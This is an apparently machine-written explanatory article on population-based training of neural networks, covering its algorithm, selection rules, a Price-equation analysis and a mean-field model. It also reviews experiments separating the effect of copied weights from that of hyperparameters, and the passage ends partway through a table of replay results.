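# Population-based training: what selection among workers favours during a training run

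## What is population-based training, and how does a run proceed?

Population-based training (PBT) trains several neural networks side by side on the same task. At intervals, the training program overwrites the weakest networks with copies of the strongest, slightly changes the copies' training settings, and continues training all the networks. The method comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) applied it to game-playing agents, machine translation and image generation. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) later adapted it to language models.

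A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. The program first computes the training loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. It then works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small distance that way. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, η is the step size, L is the training loss and ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight. A run repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

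The number η in that formula is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Training becomes unstable if η is too large and slow if it is too small. η is a hyperparameter, a training setting that gradient descent does not itself adjust. The best value often changes during a run, so practitioners commonly follow a schedule, a sequence of values over time, such as a learning rate that starts high and decays.

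Schedules matter especially in reinforcement learning, where a network, called an agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent plays an episode, such as a game, and collects a reward. Gradient descent then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's experience therefore depends on its current abilities. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) say PBT suits reinforcement learning because the data change as the agent improves, and the hyperparameters should change with them.

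### The problem in 2017

Researchers had two ways of finding good hyperparameters. In parallel search, they trained many networks at once, each with its own random settings, and kept the best one at the end. Most of that computation was wasted because only a small fraction of the networks would happen to have good settings, as Jaderberg explained in *Population based training of neural networks* (2017). Some researchers watched the runs, stopped the worst by hand, and restarted from scratch with new random settings. That gave better results sooner, according to DeepMind (2019), but took a lot of labour.

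Sequential search uses the outcome of one run to choose the settings for the next. A researcher can do this by judgement or use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to select what to try next. Jaderberg and colleagues thought sequential search would generally find better solutions, but it needs many complete runs one after another, and a single run can last weeks.

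Both approaches are also poorly suited to finding schedules. Choosing among five learning rates at each of ten stages of training gives 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, possible schedules. In practice, people fix one value for the whole run or pick a simple decay curve in advance. PBT starts exactly like parallel search, but it copies weights and settings between the networks while they train, so one round of parallel runs can achieve some of what would otherwise take many sequential runs.

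### The algorithm step by step

Each network in a PBT run is a worker, and the workers form the population. In the 2017 algorithm, each worker has its weights θ, its hyperparameters h, its latest score p and a count t of the steps it has taken. At the start, every worker has its own hyperparameters, drawn at random from a range the researchers choose. For agents in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, Jaderberg and colleagues drew learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.005.

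Each worker then repeats a loop. The first operation, `step`, makes one gradient-descent update of the weights under the worker's current hyperparameters. The second, `eval`, gives the worker a score, its fitness. For agents this was the average reward over the last ten episodes. For translation it was the BLEU score, which measures how closely a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. Fitness and training loss can be quite different, and *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) writes them as two separate functions in its mathematical model of PBT, where gradient descent lowers the loss and copying raises the fitness.

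The `ready` function then checks whether the worker has trained long enough since its last comparison with the others. If it has not, the loop returns to `step`. The amount of training between two comparisons, called the selection interval, has to be long enough for gradient descent to make a real difference. Jaderberg and colleagues used intervals of 1 to 10 million agent steps in reinforcement learning. In translation they used 2,000 gradient steps in a run of 400,000, which allows about 200 comparisons per worker.

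When a worker is ready, it enters the exploit step. The program compares the worker's fitness with that of the population and decides whether the worker should continue from its own weights or replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a stronger worker. Xu and colleagues also list the optimiser state among the things to copy, meaning the running averages of past gradients that many variants of gradient descent keep.

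The explore step immediately follows a copy. It changes the copied hyperparameters but not the copied weights, and `eval` runs once more before training resumes. A worker that keeps its own weights skips this step and also keeps its own hyperparameters, however long it has had them. The stronger worker that served as the source also continues unchanged. For a while, the two workers therefore have the same weights but slightly different hyperparameters, and they in effect compete over the next selection interval.

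When training ends, the program returns the weights of the single highest-scoring network in the population. The schedule that produced this network is a by-product, which a researcher can reconstruct from the record of copies.

None of this needs a central coordinator. Workers save their scores and checkpoints (periodic snapshots of their state) to shared storage, where any worker can read the others' scores and load a checkpoint. The published algorithm is asynchronous, so each worker runs its loop at its own speed and compares itself with whatever the others have most recently stored. This avoids idle machines but makes the comparisons uneven. A worker may look like a top performer only because better ones have not yet stored their scores, and Xu and colleagues point out that comparing the latest checkpoints favours workers that have used more computation over workers that have used it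 well. Jaderberg and colleagues also describe a partly synchronous form, in which the program waits for all or most of the workers to finish a fixed number of steps before comparing them.

### Rules for copying

The algorithm does not fix the rule for deciding whether a worker copies another in the exploit step, and Jaderberg and colleagues tried several. In one, a worker picks another at random and compares their last ten episode rewards using Welch's t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than their scatter would explain. The worker copies the other only if the other's average is higher and the difference passes the test. For example, if each worker's episode rewards have a standard deviation of 10 points, two ten-episode averages must differ by about 9.4 points to pass a two-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level.

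Truncation selection ranks the workers by fitness, and each worker in the bottom 20 per cent copies one drawn at random from the top 20 per cent. Only rank matters, so copying continues even when all the workers are nearly equal in fitness. The 20 per cent cutoff can be changed; Doulazmi and colleagues use 25 per cent.

In a binary tournament, which the 2017 paper tried on image generators, each worker picks another at random and copies it if the other's score is better, without testing whether the difference is significant. Among ten workers with different scores, the best never copies, the worst always does, and a middling one does about half the time. This averages five copies per round, compared with two under truncation at 20 per cent. Jaderberg and colleagues found that truncation worked slightly better on the image generators.

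### Rules for changing the settings

The explore step usually multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random for each one separately. The alternative is to resample. With some probability, the program replaces the copied value with a new one drawn from the original range.

Multiplying a hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 keeps the search local. A worker's descendants would need 28 downward steps in a row to get from the top of the DeepMind Lab learning-rate range to the bottom, whereas resampling can cross it in one. For the image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues used the coarser factors 0.5 and 2. Because 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, a hyperparameter that made no difference to fitness would typically drift downwards over many copies, by about 18 per cent after five steps in each direction. This follows from arithmetic rather than a published finding, but it means that selection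 may not explain all of a slow fall in the learning rate during a PBT run.

### One round with ten workers

Suppose ten workers score 50, 52, 54 and so on up to 68, with a mean of 59. In one round of truncation at 20 per cent, the workers on 50 and 52 must each copy either the worker on 66 or the worker on 68. If each of those two is copied once, and each copy performs exactly as well as its source, the scores become 54, 56, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 66, 68 and 68. The mean rises to 62.2, although no worker has trained any further.

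The best score is still 68. Copying spreads ability the population already has, and only further training can produce a worker that scores 70. A rising population average is therefore weak evidence that any network is learning, and it is better to track the best workers' scores.

In the same round, the worker scoring 68 has been training at a learning rate of 0.001, and the worker scoring 50 at 0.01, which was perhaps too high. In the exploit step, the lower-scoring worker copies the other's weights and learning rate, so the value 0.01 is no longer used. The explore step then multiplies the copy's rate by, say, 0.8, so the copy continues at 0.0008 and the original at 0.001. If the copy is among the top two at the next comparison, another worker may copy it and continue at 0.00064 or 0.00096. In the first case, the surviving weights have trained at 0.001, then 0.0008, then 0.00064, a decaying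 schedule that no one set in advance.

### A small run on record

The same mechanics appear in the log printed in Ray's *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization*, a tutorial for an open-source library that includes PBT. It uses a slightly modified toy problem from the 2017 paper. Each of the two workers has a "network" consisting of two numbers, θ₀ and θ₁, which start at 0.9. Fitness is 1.2 − (¾θ₀² + θ₁²), so the best possible score is 1.2, when both numbers are zero. Gradient descent works on a distorted version of this formula, in which two hyperparameters, h₀ and h₁, multiply the θ₀² and θ₁² terms respectively. The first worker begins with h₀ = 0 and h₁ = 1, so its training improves only θ₁. The second begins with h₀ = 1 and h₁ = 0, so its training improves only θ₀. Without copying, the first worker could never score above about 0.59, or the second above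 0.39.

The program compares the two workers every four steps. At the first comparison the scores are 0.244 and 0.064, and the second worker copies the first. At the next the scores are 0.442 and 0.268, and the second worker copies again. This time the explore step resamples h₀ and changes it from 0 to 0.92. In the previous round the program had multiplied h₀ by 1.2, which cannot change a value of 0. The second worker now has the first one's progress on θ₁ and can improve θ₀ as well. At the third comparison it leads by 0.683 to 0.528, and the first worker copies it. After 100 steps both score above 1.199.

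Neither of the original settings could have reached that score, and neither could parallel search with those two settings. The run reached it because one set of weights trained under two settings in succession. Later in the log, an ordinary perturbation multiplies a learning rate by 0.8, from 0.0345 to 0.0276. The problem is a very good illustration of why the exploit step copies weights along with settings, but it is far too small to show how well PBT works on real networks. On those, the 2017 paper reported gains over random search with the same number of workers.

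### The family tree

Each copy takes its weights from exactly one worker, so a researcher can draw the history of a run as a family tree. The initial workers are the roots, gradient descent extends the branches, and every exploit step ends one branch and splits another. Workers whose weights go back to the same initial worker form a lineage. In the ten-worker example, the lineages of the workers on 50 and 52 die out in the first round, and eight remain.

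The number of lineages can fall but never rise, because the standard algorithm never adds a newly initialised network. Resampling gives a worker new hyperparameters, but it still inherits its weights. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the full lineage trees for an image-generation run and an Atari run. In both, every final worker descended from a single initial one, although several large families had lasted a long time before that. Tracing a final worker back to the root of its tree also gives the sequence of hyperparameters under which its weights were trained.

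### Where the method comes from

PBT is a kind of evolutionary algorithm, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by keeping the better ones and altering them at random. In a plain evolutionary algorithm, these alterations are the only source of improvement, but PBT's workers also learn between rounds, and their copies inherit what they have learned. Computer scientists call such inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on traits acquired during their lives.

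In *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks*, Castillo, Arenas and colleagues compared two ways of combining evolution with learning in small networks. In the Lamarckian version, the program saved the trained weights back into the population. In the other version, training affected only a network's ranking, and its offspring inherited the untrained weights. Selection can still favour networks that learn well, which is known as the Baldwin effect. In classifying glass fragments, the two versions ended with almost the same error, 32 and 31 per cent, but the Lamarckian version needed 52 generations on average and the other 119, with wide variation between runs. Castillo and colleagues also judged the Lamarckian version more likely to get stuck at a solution that no small change improves.

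PBT goes further by selecting before training finishes. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) attributes the method's efficiency to this use of incomplete results, and uses the term "warm-starting" for beginning one model's training from another's checkpoint.

Jaderberg and colleagues consider evolutionary algorithms that tune themselves the closest relatives of PBT. Each candidate in these algorithms has its own mutation rate, which its offspring inherit with small changes, so selection acts on the rate along with the solution. A PBT worker's learning rate is inherited and selected in much the same way. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) reports that self-replicating computer programs evolved mutation rates far below the long-run optimum, because low rates bring benefits sooner. PBT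 has a similar weakness, which its inventors called greediness.

### What it costs

A population of N workers uses about N times the computation of a single run, plus a little for scoring and copying. For most tasks in the language-model experiments of Xu and colleagues, eight workers trained for 66 hours, each on four Nvidia B200 processors. That comes to 2,112 processor-hours, compared with 264 for one worker. Small networks need much less computation. Doulazmi and colleagues fitted 32 simulated-robot agents onto two processors, and their longest runs took about 30 hours.

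PBT takes about as long as a single training run if there are enough machines to run all the workers at once. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) describes PBT as finishing within the wall-clock time of a single learning process, which sequential search cannot match. With fewer machines, the workers can take turns, but the run takes longer.

Jaderberg claims in an article for a general audience that PBT adds no computational overhead. That is fair when PBT is compared with a random search that trains equally many networks, but not when it is compared with a single run whose settings are already known to be good. A researcher who has such settings would be training the other N − 1 workers to get a better schedule and some protection against a run that goes badly.

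## How does selection among workers differ from gradient descent?

Gradient descent adjusts each weight in a single network according to the derivative of the training loss with respect to that weight. A network with a million weights therefore receives a million separate corrections at each step. A weight that has no influence on the loss has a derivative of zero and does not change.

Selection works between networks and uses much less information than gradient descent. To apply truncation at 20 per cent to ten workers, the program needs only to identify the two that rank highest and the two that rank lowest. There are 1,260 possible combinations, so by a rough calculation each ranking supplies about ten bits of information, whatever the size of the networks. The ranking does not show which weights or hyperparameters made a worker good.

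Selection can use almost any score. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the fitness function need not be differentiable or match the function that gradient descent follows, although they say the two should be correlated. One example is BLEU, a score for translations. A tiny change in one weight usually leaves every word of a translation the same, so BLEU doesn't change and gives gradient descent no useful slope. In the 2017 translation runs, gradient descent trained each worker on a differentiable loss, while selection compared the workers by BLEU. The test score was 22.65, compared with 22.30 for a baseline with heavily tuned settings. Selecting on BLEU may explain only part of that gain, because PBT also adjusted the learning rate and the dropout rates (how often training randomly switches off parts of the network).

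The exploit step copies a worker's whole state, good and bad. In the image-generation runs, each worker contained two networks, a generator that made images and a discriminator that judged them. When a worker was copied, the weights and learning rates of both networks were copied too. If the generator was excellent but one of the learning rates was poor, the poor rate spread as well. A worker can also be copied because it scored high by chance in the evaluation.

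Copying can also move a worker much further than a gradient step can. Borghi and colleagues simulated 100,000 workers on the Himmelblau function, a standard test surface with four equally good low points in separate valleys. Gradient descent took workers down into nearby valleys, and copying then moved some of them from one valley to another. The population ended up concentrated around the low point at (3, 2).

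### A problem that neither worker can solve alone

The toy problem behind Ray's two-worker log is a version of one in the 2017 paper. In the original, fitness is Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which has the same maximum of 1.2. Training again follows a distorted formula, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²).

Both workers start at θ = [0.9, 0.9], where fitness is −0.42. Worker A, with h = [1, 0], can improve only θ₀, and worker B, with h = [0, 1], can improve only θ₁. By gradient descent alone, A brings θ₀ to zero while θ₁ stays at 0.9, so its fitness ends near 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. B ends with the same fitness, with θ₁ at zero and θ₀ still at 0.9. Each worker has then optimised its own training objective, so more gradient descent would not improve the fitness of either.

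The weaker worker again copies the better one every four steps. In this illustration, each step shrinks the number a worker can train by 10 per cent. After four steps, A is at [0.59, 0.90] and B is at [0.90, 0.59], and both score 0.04. If B then copies A's weights but keeps its own hyperparameters, four steps later B is at [0.59, 0.59] and scores 0.50, while A is at [0.39, 0.90] and scores 0.24, so A copies B. If they continue this way, the best score reaches 0.90 after 16 steps and 1.18 after 40. Without copying, both would score 0.39 after 40 steps.

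If B had also copied h = [1, 0] instead of keeping its own hyperparameters, both workers would have trained only θ₀ from then on, and both would have finished at 0.39 unless the explore step changed h. In describing the toy problem, Jaderberg and colleagues say only that the weaker worker copies the "solution" of the better one. The meaning is clearer from their ablations, which switch off one part of the method at a time. Copying without perturbation gave most of the improvement, and perturbation added only a little. Copying alone could not have done that if the workers had also copied h.

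The full algorithm does copy hyperparameters along with weights, so the toy problem is weak evidence about the value of finding better hyperparameters.

### Splitting a round into selection and training

In the ten-worker example, one round of copying raised the mean score from 59 to 62.2 before any worker had trained further. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates this kind of change from changes within the individuals. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as:

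Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In PBT, z is any property of a worker, such as its fitness, and z̄ is its population average. The copy number w counts the workers that carry a given worker's state after the round, including the worker itself if it survives. It averages 1 because the population has a fixed size. Δz is the change from a worker's value to the average value of its successors at the next comparison. The first term, the covariance, is positive when workers with higher z leave more successors. The second term is the average change through training and mutation, with each worker counted once per successor.

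In the example, the workers scoring 50 and 52 have w = 0, the six in the middle have w = 1, and those scoring 66 and 68 have w = 2. Only the four at the ends differ from the average copy number, and their scores are 9 and 7 points below the mean and 7 and 9 above it. The covariance is therefore (9 + 7 + 7 + 9)/10 = 3.2. This selection term accounts for the whole rise from 59 to 62.2.

The second term covers the explore step and the training up to the next comparison. Suppose the eight workers that did not copy each gain 1 point, one of the copies gains 3 points under its new learning rate, and the other loses 1. The changes total 10 points across ten workers, so the term is 1.0 and the mean rises to 63.2.

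Under truncation, the selection term is the fraction of workers replaced times the score gap between the top and bottom groups, here 0.2 × (67 − 51) = 3.2. It shrinks as the workers' scores converge and is zero when the scores are equal.

The two terms can also have opposite signs. Borghi and colleagues ran 100 simulated workers on a quadratic problem in which one hyperparameter shifted the target of the training loss away from the point of highest fitness. Median fitness jumped at each round of copying, then fell over the next 50 training steps while the loss kept falling. The selection term was therefore positive and the training term negative. A plot of fitness at the copying rounds alone would not have shown this difference.

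Because z can be any property, the equation also describes how irrelevant traits spread. Suppose the two best agents in the ten-worker population happen to turn left at the start of every episode, with no effect on their scores. Both have w = 2, so after one round four workers turn left instead of two. Gradient descent would not tend to strengthen this habit, but selection doubles its frequency because the habit is in the same networks as the useful behaviour.

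### How selection can resemble a gradient step

Frank also applies the equation with z as the list of weights. The selection term then becomes M f, where M is a table of how the weights vary together across the population and f is the list of slopes from regressing fitness on the weights. As the population narrows towards a single point, these slopes approach ordinary derivatives, so selection and gradient descent become closely related.

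Selection still differs greatly from gradient descent in practice, because it can only use variation that already exists among the workers. Forty workers differ from their average in at most 39 independent directions. Even if each worker has a million weights, copying can shift the population's average weights only along combinations of those directions, whereas gradient descent can move in any direction in which the loss has a slope. This limit follows from linear algebra and applies to each round separately, since training creates new differences before the next round. The calculation describes the population as a whole, since no single worker need have the average weights.

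PBT's inheritance is Lamarckian because copies inherit trained weights, so what a worker learns counts in the second term of the Price equation. If copies inherited only the initial weights, as in the Baldwin effect, training would affect only the fitness w. Frank argues that inheriting the initial weights leads to parameters that encode a better learning process, while inheriting the trained weights leads to parameters that encode a better response to the particular challenge.

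*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) cites Nowak and Highfield's criticism that the Price equation is a mere tautology, and Frank's reply that this is a strength. Both points apply to PBT. The equation holds exactly for any copying rule, so it is useful for analysing the record of a finished run. It cannot predict the next round on its own, because the copy numbers and the changes due to training are inputs to it. Predicting those inputs requires assumptions about how fitness determines copying and how training moves the weights.

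### A model of the whole population

In Borghi and colleagues' model, each worker trains by gradient descent with random noise. On average once per unit of time, a worker replaces its state with a copy of another worker's. The program chooses which worker to copy with probability proportional to exp(F), where F is that worker's fitness, and then adds random noise to the copied hyperparameters. In the basic model, every worker is equally likely to be replaced, whatever its fitness.

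The model describes a large population by a density f(t, θ, h), the share of workers that have weights θ and hyperparameters h at time t. This density changes according to

∂f/∂t = T[f] + E[f]

The training operator T moves workers down the loss and spreads them out through noise, without changing the hyperparameters h. The selection-mutation operator is E[f] = K ∗ (e^F f / ∫e^F f) − f. The fraction gives each kind of worker a share of the copies in proportion to exp(F). Convolving with K spreads the copies across nearby hyperparameters, as the explore step does. The −f term removes the workers that the copies replace.

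Borghi and colleagues prove that the simulated population approaches this equation as the number of workers grows without limit and the time between copying rounds shrinks to zero. The proof assumes plain gradient descent with equal noise in every direction, a loss whose steepness has an upper limit, and a positive, bounded fitness that does not change too abruptly. Their quadratic test does not meet these conditions, because a quadratic loss gets steeper without limit. The hyperparameter distributions in the simulations still became less noisy, as expected, when the population grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

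### What happens when training is much faster than selection

PBT normally takes many gradient steps between comparisons. To represent this, Borghi and colleagues multiply T by 1/ε and let ε go to zero, so that training finishes before selection acts. Under noisy gradient descent, the weights then settle into a fixed distribution for each hyperparameter setting h. In the simplest case, this distribution, μ(θ|h), is proportional to exp(−βL(θ,h)), where L is the training loss and a larger β means less noise. The weights keep fluctuating, mostly among values with low loss, and only the distribution of hyperparameters still evolves.

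Selection now judges a setting by all the weights it tends to produce. Workers with setting h receive copies in proportion to the average of exp(F) over those weights. Taking the logarithm of this average gives what Borghi and colleagues call the effective fitness:

F̄(h) = log ∫ exp(F(θ,h)) dμ(θ|h)

If the loss under each setting h has one clear minimum, F̄(h) approaches the fitness of the weights at that minimum as the noise in training disappears. PBT then searches for the setting whose fully trained network scores best.

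In this limit, copying weights also has no benefit, because training soon brings a worker to the same distribution whatever weights it copies. Only the copied hyperparameters have a lasting effect. The simplified algorithm that Borghi and colleagues derive from this limit can draw new weights from μ instead of training them. In the 2017 toy problem, by contrast, copied weights can last. A worker with h = [1, 0] never trains θ₁, so θ₁ keeps its copied value, which let the two workers solve the problem together.

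If selection and mutation are both weak, the equation for the hyperparameter density ρ(t,h) simplifies further to

∂ρ/∂t = ρ(F̄ − ⟨F̄⟩) + (σ²/2)Δρ

where ⟨F̄⟩ is the population's average effective fitness and σ is the strength of mutation. Biologists know this form as a replicator-mutator equation. The first term makes a setting more common if its effective fitness is above average and less common if it is below, just as a gene's frequency changes with its reproductive success. The second, a diffusion term, spreads the population to neighbouring settings.

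### The convergence theorem

Borghi and colleagues then prove that, in the fast-training limit, the population's average hyperparameters approach the best setting h*. For any tolerance, strong enough selection pressure brings the squared distance from h* below it. The part of that distance due to the starting point shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time. With a starting squared distance of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound requires about 5.3 units, during which each worker copies another about five times.

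The theorem assumes that F̄ is continuous and has a single highest point, with no distant settings whose values come arbitrarily close to that maximum. F̄ must also fall away at a suitable rate far from h*, and the initial population must include settings around h*. The result concerns the average, so mutation can keep individual workers scattered.

A more basic restriction is that h* is one fixed setting. Once training reaches equilibrium, the effective fitness of a setting no longer depends on time, so the best learning rate stays the same. PBT's main attraction in 2017 was that it could find a schedule. The theorem supports the idea that selection can find good hyperparameters, but it does not explain why changing them during a run should help.

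Real PBT runs also differ from the model. Jaderberg and colleagues used 10 to 80 workers in reinforcement learning, and Xu and colleagues used eight for most of their language-model tasks. In populations this small, chance can eliminate a good setting, whereas the model describes the average behaviour of a large population. Truncation selection copies workers by rank instead of in proportion to exp(F). Borghi and colleagues sketch how to include ranks in the equation but leave the rigorous proof to future work.

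The equilibrium assumption is probably the hardest to defend. Practitioners use PBT while the networks are still improving, so a worker's score depends on both its current settings and how long and how well its lineage has trained. Borghi and colleagues list finite populations and training away from equilibrium among the extensions still to be made.

Borghi and colleagues tested the idea on a small reinforcement-learning task, training 500 neural networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. They used truncation at 20 per cent, with 300, 500 or 1,000 training steps between comparisons. Averaging each worker's fitness over more of its recent episodes gave steadier scores and faster improvement, which they take as support for effective fitness. However, they used a plain average, whereas F̄ is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. A plain average reduces measurement noise, and that alone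 could explain the improvement.

### When variable results are an advantage

The choice between these two averages matters because exponentials give extra weight to high scores. Suppose the fitness of workers with a given setting follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The average of exp(F) is then the integral of exp(x) times the normal density, whose exponent is x − (x − m)²/2s². Completing the square turns this into

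m + s²/2 − (x − m − s²)²/2s²

The last part is the exponent of another normal density, which integrates to 1. This leaves exp(m + s²/2), so F̄ = m + s²/2, the mean plus half the variance.

In an invented example, a steady setting has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its effective fitness is 1.0 + 0.02 = 1.02. A variable setting has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so its effective fitness is 0.9 + 0.32 = 1.22. With equal numbers of workers on each, the variable setting would receive about 55 per cent of the copies despite its lower mean score.

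This result depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c², so the variable setting leads only if c is greater than one third. Dividing every score by ten puts the steady setting ahead, at 0.100 against 0.093, although the networks are unchanged. Under truncation, the same rescaling would have no effect, because it doesn't change the ranking.

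The convergence theorem and the algorithm strengthen selection in different ways. In the theorem, Borghi and colleagues multiply F̄ by a constant, which cannot change which setting has the highest value. In their test problems, they multiply the fitness F by 100 before taking the exponential, which can change which setting is best, as the two invented settings show. Their quadratic test avoids this problem because the best setting there has no noise, whatever the factor.

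The rule for replacing workers matters just as much. Variable settings produce more very low scores as well as more very high ones, but in the basic model a low score does not raise a worker's chance of being replaced. Borghi and colleagues also give a version in which that chance is proportional to exp(−F), though they do not analyse it further. Under this version, if the two invented settings were present in equal numbers, the variable one would account for 55 per cent of the workers copied but 60 per cent of those replaced, so it would become less common. It would also become less common under truncation at 20 per cent, because it would supply about 80 per cent of the top fifth but 92 per cent of the bottom fifth.

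These calculations assume that training gives each worker a fresh score between rounds, independent of the weights it copied. In a real run, workers copy the weights that produced good results, and the weights that produced bad results are discarded. This can favour a variable setting, especially since PBT returns only the best worker at the end. The best of 20 workers would score about 2.4 on average with the variable setting and about 1.4 with the steady one. This advantage is real only if the scores reflect differences in the weights rather than measurement noise.

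## Does the gain come from copied weights or from better hyperparameters?

An exploit step copies a network's weights together with the hyperparameters it trained under, so either could explain a good result. In the 2017 toy problem, copying weights was enough to find the solution. In Borghi and colleagues' model, when training is much faster than selection, only the copied hyperparameters have a lasting effect. Real training runs fall between these two cases. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by switching off one kind of copying, or by reusing the hyperparameters from a finished run without its weights.

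### The 2017 results

Jaderberg and colleagues reported these gains from PBT. The game scores are percentages of human performance.

| Task | Workers | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | 36% | 39% |
| English-to-German translation (test BLEU) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |

For the games, the baseline was a random search with the same number of workers, trained for the same number of steps. Each score is for the best agent in the population, averaged over the levels or games. For translation, the baseline was a model tuned by hand and by Bayesian optimisation. The paper also mentions a random search for translation, and 32 workers trained without PBT, so it is unclear how many runs the figure of 22.30 is based on.

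The gains varied a lot between levels. PBT scored higher on 12 of the 15 DeepMind Lab levels, tied on one and was slightly lower on two. In StarCraft II, it more than doubled the score for building marines, from 0.17 to 0.37, but made no difference to the score for collecting minerals and gas.

The Atari runs, which Jaderberg and colleagues repeated three times, also show the effect of population size. With ten workers, PBT did worse than random search on two of the four games, but with 20 or more it did better on all four. PBT with 40 workers beat random search with 80 on every game, scoring 8,124 to 6,506 on Ms. Pac-Man, so switching to PBT helped more on these games than doubling the number of independent runs.

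None of this separates the two explanations, because random search copies neither weights nor hyperparameters.

### Switching off one kind of copying

Jaderberg and colleagues therefore ran two partial versions of PBT on four DeepMind Lab levels, with 20 workers each. In one, workers copied and perturbed hyperparameters but kept their own weights. In the other, they copied weights but kept their original hyperparameters. The scores were:

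| Level | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT beat random search on all four levels. Copying only weights beat random search on two, and copying only hyperparameters beat it on one. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that combining the two performs best.

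On the horseshoe level, copying only hyperparameters lowered the score by 33.2 points compared with random search, and copying only weights lowered it by 21.1. If the two effects added up, full PBT, which copies both, would have scored about 23, but it scored 87.5. Adding the effects also underestimates full PBT's score on the non-match level and in the maze, and slightly overestimates it on the watermaze. It therefore makes little sense to divide the gain into percentages from weights and from hyperparameters. Copying either one may help mainly when the other is copied too.

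There are plausible reasons for this. If workers copy only weights, one with a harmful learning rate keeps it for the whole run and may ruin every good network it receives. If workers copy only hyperparameters, one with a damaged network must continue training it, and may receive settings that suit a better-trained network.

These scores have no error margins, so small differences mean little. Random search scored 77.4 on the horseshoe level with 20 workers and 75.4 with 40, although the best of 40 runs should on average be better than the best of 20. Chance can evidently change a score by at least two points.

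The partial versions also don't fully separate the two effects. In the weights-only version, the workers still had different hyperparameters. A network might train at a high learning rate in one worker, then be copied into another and continue at a lower one. Its weights then follow a schedule, even though no worker changed its settings. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes the same effect in a study of memory in neural networks. Nine agents copied weights but not hyperparameters, and good sets of weights could "jump" between configurations, creating an implicit adaptive schedule. A gain in the weights-only version could come from inherited weights, from this implicit schedule, or from both.

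The hyperparameters-only version excludes inherited weights, but it doesn't separate the benefit of finding good values from the benefit of changing them during the run. It also makes selection less reliable, because a worker may score well thanks to its weights and pass on hyperparameters that had little to do with its success.

### Fixing the final hyperparameters

In a further test on DeepMind Lab, Jaderberg and colleagues took the hyperparameters that PBT had reached by the end of training and kept them fixed throughout a new run, which did worse than full PBT. They concluded that PBT's strength lay in adapting the hyperparameters during training, not merely in finding good values.

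The test shows that the final values alone cannot reproduce the result. But the fixed runs lacked both the changing schedule and the copied weights of full PBT, so the test cannot separate their effects. The final values are also a weak choice for a whole run. On some levels PBT lowered the learning rate during training, and a rate that suits the last stage may be much too low for the first. A better constant rate might have narrowed the gap. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, and there too the final settings helped fresh runs but did not match full PBT.

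### Copying weights when all the settings are the same

Doulazmi and colleagues removed the hidden schedule by giving all 32 workers the same default hyperparameters for the whole run. The workers differed only by chance, such as in their random starting weights and the situations they met. At each comparison, the weakest workers copied the weights of the strongest, and nothing else changed. Doulazmi and colleagues compared this population with 32 independent agents that had the same settings, and repeated the experiment with seven random seeds.

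Copying weights improved the results on two simulated-robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Better hyperparameters can't explain this, because there were none to find. Probably some agents discovered a good way of moving by luck, and copying let others build on it. Jaderberg and colleagues had also suggested in 2017 that agents which are lucky in exploring their environment quickly spread to more workers.

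On other tasks, copying made the population do worse than the independent agents, which Doulazmi and colleagues attribute to a loss of diversity. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, ordinary PBT, which also tunes the hyperparameters, did worse than copying alone, so all of its benefit over independent training came from copied weights. Doulazmi and colleagues conclude that a "non-negligible share" of the gains of population-based methods comes from exploration luck.

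### Replaying a schedule on a fresh network

The opposite test is to train a new network from random weights, using the schedule from the best final network's family tree. If the schedule explains the gain, the new network should do about as well as the original.

In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2026) ran this test on a variant of PBT that restarts from partly reset weights when progress stalls. They ran the method eight times on each task, with eight workers per population, and replayed the best schedule from each run with new starting weights and random seeds. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, with the range of that middle half in brackets.

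| Task | Original run | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy, %) | 73.0 (72.6–73.3) | 73.4 (73.1–73.9) |
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy, %) | 92.8 (92.6–92.9) | 93.0 (92.9–93.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST (accuracy, %) | 95.0 (94.8–95.1) | 95.0 (94.9–95.1) |
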